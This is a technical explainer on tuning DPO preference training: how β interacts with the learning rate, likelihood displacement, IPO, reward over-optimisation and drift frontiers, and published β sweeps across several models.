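Whichever optimiser is used, the same DPO loss can also correspond to different margins, because the loss depends on β and the margin only through their product. For example, a margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. To show this effect in training, Kruzhilov compared pairs of SGD runs with different β, adjusting the learning rate η so that η times β was the same in both.

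| Dataset and model | β in the two runs | Final validation loss | Final drift (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.81 and 0.28 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.72 and 0.12 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.06 and 1.33 |

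The losses do not always match this well. On HH-RLHF, a noisier set of human preferences, they differed by up to 0.03 early on and converged only by the last epoch. Even so, choosing β by final validation loss would be close to choosing at random in all four cases, and the choice affects performance. In the first pair, the run with less drift won 62% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a model, and the other run won 49%, after correcting for length.

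A small β also flattens the loss curve. Every run starts at a loss of log 2, or 0.693. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.001 lowers it only to 0.644, while a margin of 10 nats at β = 0.1 lowers it to 0.313. The loss can therefore stay near 0.69 even when the model has moved a long way from the reference.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract the starting value from the loss and divide by β:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta m}}{2}$$

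Neither operation changes which model minimises the loss. The slope becomes −σ(−βm), which starts at −½ for every β. With a tolerance τ on this slope, training stops at m = (1/β)·log((1 − τ)/τ), so the margin is proportional to 1/β, with no dead zone and no peak. As β approaches zero, the loss tends to −m/2, which never levels off, and training at that limit was less stable than at any positive β he tried.

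Rescaling the loss makes sweeps easier to read but produces about the same models. Under SGD, the rescaled loss takes the same steps as the standard loss if the learning rate is multiplied by β. Over eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, the rescaled and standard versions had length-corrected win rates of 55.5% and 54.7%, and no benchmark score differed significantly. In a single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, where the standard losses nearly coincided, the rescaled losses ended at −17.5 and −9.0. With AdamW, rescaling would barely change the steps, because AdamW is almost insensitive to a constant factor in the loss, but the loss curve would still track the margin.

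### Unanimous labels make the best margin infinite

The stopping rule needs a tolerance because the loss on a pair with a single verdict keeps falling as the margin grows. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how this weakens the KL constraint. When one response always wins, the fitted difference in reward is infinite. It remains infinite when divided by any β, however large, so the ideal model gives the losing response a probability of zero.

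This can happen even when people disagree about a pair, because a single recorded verdict always looks unanimous. Even with three verdicts on a pair, all three will favour response A about half the time if 80% of people prefer it. In a large network, the margins cannot grow independently, since similar pairs with opposite labels affect the same parameters. But the loss on any one pair with unanimous verdicts keeps falling as its margin grows. In practice, much of the drift that the theory attributes to β depends on the number of training steps and the learning rate.

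Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrated this with three possible responses and one recorded preference for each pair, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO converged to always choosing A at every β they tried. DPO also pushes a response that never wins towards zero probability. This case is probably more common in real data, because many responses in a small dataset appear once and lose.

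Classic RLHF has some protection here, more or less by accident. A reward model trained on the same preference labels should in principle also give infinite rewards, but developers regularise it and it underfits, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can balance them. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a replacement loss, IPO (identity preference optimisation), which gives each pair a finite target:

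$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\beta\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO's target margin is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 50 nats at β = 0.01. If training overshoots the target, the gradient changes sign and brings the margin back. When two responses have equal reference probabilities and one always wins, the best model under IPO gives the winner a probability of 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while the best model under DPO gives it 100% at all three.

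When judges disagree about a pair, the squared loss has a smaller target margin. If they split 75 to 25, the loss is smallest at half the usual margin, or 2.5 nats at β = 0.1, compared with 11 nats for DPO. A value of β tuned for one loss is therefore a poor guess for the other. The two losses also differ in how β affects step size. With the leading factor of β shown above, the squared loss has an initial slope of −1 at every β. Kruzhilov analyses a version without that factor, whose initial slope is −1/β, so a smaller β makes the early steps larger.

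Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with a handful of possible responses. Their proof that IPO has a single optimum assumes that the data cover every response the reference model might write. Without that coverage, infinitely many models can minimize the loss, as with DPO, so IPO's finite target limits the margin on the recorded pairs without limiting how far the model drifts from the reference.

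### Probability can move to responses outside the data

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example of that gap. A prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A model that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The model that PPO should reach | 1 | 0 | 0 |

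Let a and b be the trained model's probabilities for y₁ and y₂. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, so those terms cancel and the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b = 0 and a > 0, so a can be 1, 0.1 or 0.001. The remaining probability can go to y₃, which is not in the preference data. PPO's KL penalty prevents this because the reference model gives y₃ zero probability, so any probability on y₃ makes the penalty infinite.

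That zero is a simplification, since language models give almost every response some probability. Suppose the reference gives y₃ one chance in a million. The model in the middle row then has a drift of about 12 nats, which at β = 0.1 carries a penalty of about 1.2 points of reward, compared with 0.07 for always answering y₁. PPO would still end up producing y₃ and y₁ in a 9:1 ratio if its reward model scored y₃ about 1.5 points above y₁. At β = 0.01, a gap of 0.15 points would be enough. The penalty on sampled responses therefore discourages drift without ruling it out, and it protects the model only while errors in the reward model are small enough relative to β.

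Xu and colleagues, whose benchmark results favour PPO, prove more generally that every model PPO can produce from a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot produce every model that minimises that loss. They then trained small networks on 8 prompts with 8 possible responses. In one case, DPO raised the probability of a response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO kept their probability low.

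The theorem concerns which solutions are possible. A training run starts at the reference model and moves in small steps, so it might never get near the bad ones. Whether it gets near them depends on how fitting one preference pair changes the probabilities of other responses.

### How a chosen response loses probability

The loss is the same whether a margin of 10 nats comes from the chosen response gaining 5 nats and the rejected one losing 5, or from the chosen response losing 20 and the rejected one losing 30. Chosen responses can therefore become less probable while the loss falls, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Many researchers have observed it. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), for instance, both log-probabilities could fall when a 410-million-parameter model moved from SFT to DPO, while probability concentrated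 on outputs the model was already confident in.

Displacement could not happen if a model stored a separate score for every response. Each step would raise the chosen score and lower the rejected one by the same amount, and the chosen response would become more probable. In a neural network the two responses share parameters, so pushing one down can drag the other with it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the effect of one small SGD step. For the log-probability of the chosen response, it is

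$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\approx\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left(\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r\right)$$

where g_c and g_r are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. The first term in brackets is the gain from pushing the chosen response up. The second is the side effect of pushing the rejected response down, and it wins when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is long enough. If g_r is twice as long as g_c, an angle of less than 60 degrees will do. β and η multiply the whole expression, so for a given step they affect the speed of displacement and not its direction. A developer who sees chosen responses losing probability should not expect a larger β to reverse the trend by itself.

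Razin and colleagues showed the effect by training models on a single prompt with two one-token responses, which rules out long texts and conflicting examples as the cause. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability shifted to other spellings of "yes".

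Their explanation starts from how a model scores a token, which is by taking the inner product of the token's vector and an internal vector (the hidden state) for the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This can raise the score of the wrong token. Suppose three tokens lie on a line from negative to positive meaning, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". The step lowers the score of "No" by less than that of "Never", so the margin improves, but it also raises the score of "Yes".

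For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for each pair. It adds up the hidden states over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. This is the bracket in the formula above with its sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. The derivation treats hidden states as freely adjustable and sets a number of coefficients to one, so the score needs to be tested empirically. On subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen responses lost more probability when the score was higher, and gained probability on the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

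In another experiment from the same paper, DPO made a model less safe. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts and was then trained with DPO on the resulting pairs, with refusals ranked above compliance. The model refused 74.4% of the prompts before training and 33.4% afterwards, with a similar drop on held-out prompts. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so most of the data taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, and probability moved from refusals to harmful answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar (after adjusting for length) raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an ordinary SFT term to the loss also raised it, but by less.

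Later papers focus instead on the rejected response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that driving its probability to zero minimises the loss whatever the chosen response's probability is. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, argue that training increasingly does this. They find that the loss's derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability is larger than the one for the chosen response by a factor of π(y_c)/π(y_r), which becomes very large as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. In their toy model of 4 prompts and 10 responses, the probabilities of the chosen responses rose at first and later fell, while responses outside the data became more likely.

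The ratio explodes partly because the derivatives are taken with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal and opposite, and both shrink as the margin grows. Explaining why the chosen response's probability falls therefore still requires shared parameters, and Yan and colleagues do note that the two responses often have many tokens and patterns in common.

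*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* offers a more benign explanation for a fall in the chosen response's probability. It proves that a step raises a response's probability when the response's true win rate exceeds the rate that the current model implies, and lowers it otherwise. The probability may therefore fall because earlier steps pushed the implied win rate above the true one. This cannot explain the single-prompt experiments, where the chosen token won every comparison and still lost nearly all its probability.

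The papers' results also seem to conflict on whether using a model's own samples helps. In Yan and colleagues' toy model, displacement was milder when both responses started out fairly likely, as they would if the model had written them. Yet the pairs in the refusal experiment came from the model being trained. Similarity between the responses probably explains the difference, since a model that nearly always refuses will produce pairs of refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups blame pairs of similar responses but measure similarity in different ways, so there is no agreed way to filter them out. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) proposes changing the divergence in the objective instead.

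A fall in the log-probabilities of chosen responses does not measure drift, because the model may never have been likely to write those responses. Razin and colleagues call this fall likelihood displacement and consider it often harmless in general instruction-following, since DPO often improves benchmark scores there.

### What to log

An operator should measure drift at regular checkpoints, using fresh responses to a fixed set of held-out prompts, and log it per response and per token. Small values are noisy. In one of Kruzhilov's runs, the first estimate was −0.003 nats per token, which means only that the drift was close to zero.

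Operators should log the margin before multiplying it by β. Training libraries commonly report the difference in implicit rewards, which has to be divided by β before runs are compared. A few pairs can dominate the mean, so the log should also include the median and the 95th percentile. The chosen and rejected log-probabilities should be plotted separately, because their difference hides displacement. The learning rate, its schedule and the optimiser should be reported alongside β, because β alone gives little indication of how far the model should have moved.

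| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Margin and drift both stay near zero | Steps too small | Raise the learning rate before lowering β |
| Margin grows but the loss barely falls | Small β | Follow the margin instead of the loss |
| Margin grows while chosen and rejected log-probabilities both fall | Displacement | Read fresh samples and look for pairs with near-identical responses |
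| Drift grows while the margin is flat | Probability moving among responses outside the pairs | Read fresh samples and consider stopping |

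## Measuring reward against drift and detecting over-optimisation

Training logs show how far a model has moved from its reference (its drift), but not whether its answers got better. To measure both, a developer has to plot quality against drift at several values of β and at several points in each run. The upper edge of that plot is the reward-drift frontier. If quality falls as drift grows, that is a sign of over-optimisation. DPO runs over-optimise too, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit.

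### Drawing the frontier

The developer trains one model at each of several values of β, keeping the data, learning rate and number of steps the same, and saves checkpoints during training. Each checkpoint then answers the same held-out prompts. The developer uses those answers to estimate the drift, and has them scored by the best available judge of true quality. Each checkpoint is then plotted as one point, with drift on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical.

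Suppose three runs give these results (the numbers are invented):

| β | Checkpoint | Drift (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Halfway | 4 | 52% |
| 0.1 | End | 9 | 58% |
| 0.03 | Halfway | 12 | 61% |
| 0.03 | End | 30 | 60% |
| 0.01 | Halfway | 25 | 63% |
| 0.01 | End | 90 | 49% |

The final checkpoint at β = 0.03 is below the frontier because the same run had a higher win rate and less drift at the halfway point. The run at β = 0.01 produced both the best and the worst model in the table. A developer who looked only at final checkpoints would choose β = 0.03 and conclude that 0.01 was too loose, although stopping the 0.01 run earlier would have given a better model.

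In real use nobody can measure true quality directly, so researchers often simulate it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, used one reward model as the "gold" standard to label pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on those pairs for two epochs, with three random seeds, then used the gold model to compare the trained model's summaries with the chosen ones in the data. At β = 0.01, DPO reached its best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then got worse as drift grew. Since the same model labelled the pairs and judged the results, a difference between labelling and judging criteria cannot explain the decline.

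Nguyen and colleagues put the square root of the KL divergence on the horizontal axis, as many papers do. With normally distributed rewards, the ideal gain in reward is proportional to this square root, so the ideal frontier is a straight line. Squaring a value on the axis gives the KL divergence, so 5.5 means about 30 nats.

Sampling noise makes small differences on such a plot unreliable. A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 4-point gap between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score also tends to overstate its quality. If a dozen checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. A developer should therefore score the selected checkpoint again on new prompts.

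### DPO against PPO in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues plotted a frontier of this kind in the paper that introduced DPO. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They did 22 training runs across DPO, PPO and two simpler methods, using β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO and target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the whole-response KL on test prompts. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL, and it even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

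That last comparison is more informative about PPO than about DPO. No method can beat perfect optimisation of the true reward under a KL penalty, so DPO's lead means PPO fell well short of the best model for its own objective. The cause was either poor settings or noisy optimisation. The task also suited DPO, because the classifier ranked every pair consistently and quality had only one dimension.

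On Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues compared single models rather than frontiers. They trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with DPO and with PPO, and had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO about 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. They had not meaningfully tuned DPO's β, so DPO might have done better. But they did not report how far these models had drifted, and the 4-point gap could reflect different positions on the same frontier.

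Whether DPO or PPO ranked first depended on the judge and its prompt. In a direct comparison, with DPO sampling at a temperature of 0.25, human raters preferred DPO's summary to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary of the important points, but only 47% of the time when the prompt left out conciseness. DPO's lead was larger on news articles, which neither model had trained on, where it won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

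Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO baseline for single-turn dialogue, because the public PPO model they tried did no better than the base Pythia-2.8B model, whatever prompt or temperature they used. DPO's win rate on this task peaked early and later dipped slightly, and they asked whether the dip was over-optimisation. Two of them, Rafailov and Finn, studied the question with other colleagues a year later.

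### Quality that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βm), which is zero once the margin m reaches 1/β. They used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts, after one epoch and at four intermediate checkpoints.

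For all three losses, win rate first rose with drift and then fell. In the runs with the loosest constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their highest win rate about 25% of the way through the epoch, and it then declined while drift kept growing. One epoch was about 720 steps, so the best checkpoint came at around step 180, 30 steps after the learning rate finished warming up. Advice to train DPO for one epoch can therefore lead to far too much training when β is small.

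At the same settings, the smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones, had lower win rates, and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model gained more quality for a given amount of drift, and its quality declined less. This is encouraging for larger models, but results from three model sizes below 7 billion parameters are weak evidence about models with hundreds of billions.

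IPO ended with less drift than DPO at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. IPO's finite target margin, which is 1/β in this study's version, probably explains part of the difference in drift, but it cannot be the whole explanation because SLiC also has a finite stopping point and behaved much like DPO. IPO reduces a margin that exceeds its target, while SLiC only stops increasing it, which may be why IPO held up better.

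Other experiments have found the same pattern with different models and data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues saw it with DPO and SLiC when they trained Gemma2-2b on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* reports a more severe case, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries with DPO at β = 0.01. Its win rate against the reference model it started from was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

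Good settings can nearly eliminate the decline. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searched over six values of β and four learning rates for Qwen2.5-7B on the same dialogue dataset. In the DPO run for which it reports compute use, the win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%. With 1,000 test responses the standard error is about 1 point, so this 0.3-point fall is indistinguishable from noise. Loose constraints and long training create a risk of over-optimisation, but a DPO run can finish before over-optimisation begins.

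Part of the cause is that the loss does not control responses outside the data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree with three options at each step. They first trained it to imitate three example paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the data. The trends were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, although the amounts varied considerably between repeated DPO runs. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but it cannot show how often, because a real run would use far more than one preference.

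### A formula for the hump

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues summarised their curves with a formula that Gao and colleagues had earlier fitted to RLHF with a separate reward model:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here a and b are fitted constants, and b is unrelated to the KL coefficient. R is the gain in quality, which is zero when the model has not moved from the reference model. A win rate does not start at zero, so fitting the formula to win rates requires first subtracting the reference model's win rate.

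The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R(d^*)=b\,d^*$$

For example, if a = 10 and b = 4, with R in percentage points, the gain peaks at 18 points when d = 4.5, or about 20 nats of drift. The gain falls to zero when d reaches e times its value at the peak, or 7.4 times the drift, which is 148 nats in this example.

The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support a hump on the square-root axis without favouring the logarithm. If both curves start at zero, they give the following shares of the best gain, whatever the constants are:

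| Drift, as a multiple of drift at the peak | Gain kept under d(a − b log d) | Gain kept under a quadratic in d |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 85% | 75% |
| ½ | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |

Both curves are flat near the top, so a model with half the ideal drift keeps more than 90% of the gain. In the example, stopping at 10 nats instead of 20 would lower the win rate by about 1 or 2 points, which a test on 256 prompts could not detect. Since the peak is so hard to locate precisely, it makes sense to err towards less drift. The curves differ widely at four times the ideal drift, so neither is reliable beyond the measured range.

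### Measures that keep improving

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model has memorised its training pairs and gets worse at ranking unseen ones. He and colleagues found that, as drift grew, their DPO model ranked held-out pairs more and more accurately, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. The model was still learning preferences between other models' responses, but this no longer improved its own responses.

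Accuracy on held-out pairs therefore cannot be used to detect the decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no relationship between this accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak positive relationship for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures; the relationship disappeared among models of the same size. The training objective's loss did not predict win rate any better.

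The margin has the same weakness. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a wider gap between the log-probabilities of better and worse responses did not reliably raise a model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Very wide gaps were associated with lower win rates, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. Making the better responses more likely did not reliably raise the win rate either.

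Many developers treat a fall in the log-probability of chosen responses as an alarm, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues explain why it should happen in a healthy run. Before DPO, developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average log-ratio on such samples is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

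This can never be positive, so any model that moves away from its reference makes the reference's own responses less likely on average. The argument is weaker if the chosen responses came from a much stronger model and the reference was never trained on them.

When they plotted win rate against this quantity on held-out pairs, win rate rose at first as the chosen responses lost probability, and began to fall only after they had lost a good deal more. The direction of change is therefore a poor guide to whether the model is improving. In the Llama-3 experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch lost more in each of the next three, yet the first epoch did no harm and the later ones ruined the model. A fall is dangerous when the probability goes to bad responses, as in the refusal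 experiment by Razin and colleagues, and only fresh samples can show where it went.

Length is more useful to watch, though it explains only part of the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how well response length predicted a model's implicit reward. It predicted reward best in the smallest models and at low drift, which suggests that a model with little capacity or little room to drift relies on simple features first. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed the frontier, but quality still peaked and then fell, and the penalised model did worse than the standard one at low drift. Developers who control length should still check for a decline in quality.

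### Separate skills at thirteen values of β

A single win rate can also hide a loss in one skill behind gains in others. Pollanen's *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) looked for such losses by training three 7-billion-parameter base models, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen-1.5, at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Every run started from a fresh copy of the base model and lasted 200 steps with four pairs per step. The tests were 14 short questions on logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and resistance to false claims. Each score is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, adjusted for length, so a positive score favours the right answer. The table gives some results for Mistral.

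| β | Logic | Arithmetic | Format | DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 2.81 | 4.44 | 1.4 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 2.66 | −1.11 | 6.7 |
| 0.008 | 0.16 | 2.67 | −1.11 | 7.3 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 2.71 | −1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.010 | 0.04 | 2.75 | −0.90 | 5.3 |
| 0.012 | 0.15 | 2.72 | −1.09 | 4.5 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 | 2.67 | −1.17 | 5.0 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 2.47 | −1.24 | 8.3 |

The logic score is positive at only three values of β, all near 0.01. Pollanen describes this as a narrow pocket with sharp boundaries, similar to a phase transition in physics. The evidence for a pocket is thin. Over five random seeds at β = 0.006, Mistral's logic score had a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the largest of the three positive values is only 0.16. Each logic score also averages only three questions. At β = 0.01 the questions scored −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so the model preferred the wrong answer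 on two of them, and a single syllogism made the average positive. The sweep does show that one run at one β is a poor basis for conclusions about a particular skill. LLaMA-2's logic score varied far less between seeds, and Qwen's scores changed smoothly with β.

For LLaMA-2, the correlation between the final DPO margin and the logic score was −0.91 over the 13 runs, so selecting the run with the largest margin would have meant selecting one of the worst at logic. But a correlation does not measure the size of an effect, and Pollanen also describes LLaMA-2's logic as frozen throughout the sweep. The correlation probably reflects small changes in a score that was poor at every β. For Mistral, the same correlation was +0.27. Together with the summarisation results, these findings are good reason not to select models by margin, but they do not show that a large margin generally damages reasoning.

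Pollanen also tested whether a period at a higher β leaves lasting damage. One group of Mistral runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and the other trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02, then 200 at β = 0.01. Over five seeds, the second group had lower average scores in logic (−0.12 against +0.29) and format (−1.02 against −0.76). The difference in logic had a p-value of 0.03 in a paired t-test and 0.06 in a test with fewer assumptions. But the second group trained for twice as long, and longer DPO training can lower quality even when β stays the same. Separating the two explanations would require a third group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01.

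*The Viscosity of Logic* describes a larger β as stronger alignment pressure, the reverse of its role in the RLHF objective. That description fits a short run in which β scales the gradient, because training ends long before the margin levels off and a larger β moves the model further in the same number of steps. Pollanen's runs were short, at 800 pairs, but they used AdamW, which cancels most of the scaling, so the description needs further support. The margins in the table would support it if they are in nats, because they are generally larger at the high end of the β range than at the low end. But margins in training logs commonly include the factor of β already. If these do, 1.4 at β = 0.0005 means 2,800 nats and 8.3 at β = 0.1 means 83 nats, so the smaller β separated the pairs far more. Pollanen gives no drift measurements that would show which runs moved furthest from the base model.

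*Capability Traps in DPO*, a poster at ICML 2026, is probably the published version of this study. Like the preprint, it tests three open models, finds that performance on logic fell in one of them as the preference score rose, and reports lasting harm after a brief period of aggressive training. But the poster's summary reports this harm in mathematics and formatting, whereas the preprint found it in logic and formatting. The advice to test several skills is therefore more certain than any claim about which skills are at risk.

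### Warning signs

| Sign | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate falls over several checkpoints while drift rises | The run has passed its best point, according to that judge | That β is too small, since the run may only be too long |
| Win rate dips by a few points at one checkpoint | Very little, if the test used a few hundred prompts | Over-optimisation, unless later checkpoints or a larger test confirm the dip |
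| Accuracy on held-out pairs rises | The model ranks recorded responses better | That it writes better responses |
| The margin keeps growing | Training is still separating the pairs | Whether quality is rising or falling |
| Chosen responses lose probability | The model is moving away from the responses in the data | Harm, because the same fall accompanies improvement |
| Responses get longer | The model may be exploiting a preference for length | That quality has fallen; steady length does not rule out a fall either |
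| One skill gets worse while the overall win rate holds | The average may be hiding a loss | That β caused the loss, without several seeds and many more questions |
| Seeds disagree at the same β | A single run is unreliable at that setting | Whether the training or the test is the source of the variation |

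## Choosing the coefficient for a model, dataset and task

The best β for a DPO run depends on the model, the reference model, the preference data, the learning rate and the test used to compare runs. Developers can take search ranges from published experiments, but there is no formula for the best value. Because the best β depends on the learning rate and vice versa, a developer has to search over both. Using short runs on the target model can save most of the compute this search would otherwise take.

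### An early sweep over β alone

In 2023, two open recipes for chat models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, set β to 0.1. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether 0.1 was a good choice. They trained the recipes' SFT models, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B, with DPO on UltraFeedback for up to three epochs at five values of β. They later added a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B. The scores are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

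| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Collapsed | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | – | – | Collapsed |

The best β was five to ten times smaller than the one in the recipes and close to values that harmed the models. Halving β from its best value removed almost half of Mistral-7B's gain from DPO. The same change left Tulu-2-7B worse than before DPO, and halving β again made it produce degenerate text.

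Smaller differences in the table mean little. With about 800 prompts, a win rate of 16% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the sweep cannot show whether 0.01 or 0.02 is better for Mistral-7B. The uneven scores for Qwen2-1.5B are probably noise too. Some of the unevenness may also come from how Liu and colleagues chose which checkpoint to score in each run. They used validation loss, which in later experiments was a poor way to choose checkpoints.

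Their measurements suggest why a smaller β first helps and then hurts. Before DPO, Mistral-7B gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 43.5% of held-out pairs. DPO raised this share to 49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. This matches the theory, in which a large β preserves the reference model's preferences even where they are wrong. But a smaller β also changed the probabilities of a few tokens more extremely. Among frequent tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most probability, and at β = 0.01 the average response was 75% longer than before DPO. When β was lowered from 0.01 to 0.005, the model ranked more pairs correctly but its answers got worse.

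The best β also depends on the reference model. When Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral-7B with the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the best β rose from 0.01 to 1.0 and the score from 16.25 to 20.25. Staying close to the reference does less harm when the reference is better than the model being trained. But with the same reference, Tulu-2-7B, which comes from a different model family, never scored above its starting point and collapsed at every β of 0.1 or below. A developer who changes the reference model should therefore expect to search for β again.

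### Learning rate and β on five model sizes

A sweep over β at one learning rate finds the best β only for that learning rate, because the two together determine how far a run moves the model. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied β and the learning rate on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Each base model was first fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, then trained with DPO for one epoch on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a set of about 259,000 preference pairs released with Olmo 3. Every model received all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three β values (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). Models for which these seemed insufficient received further settings, bringing the total to 70 runs. Four chat benchmarks, scored by language models, measured the quality of open-ended answers. Seven benchmarks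 with fixed answers covered science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following.

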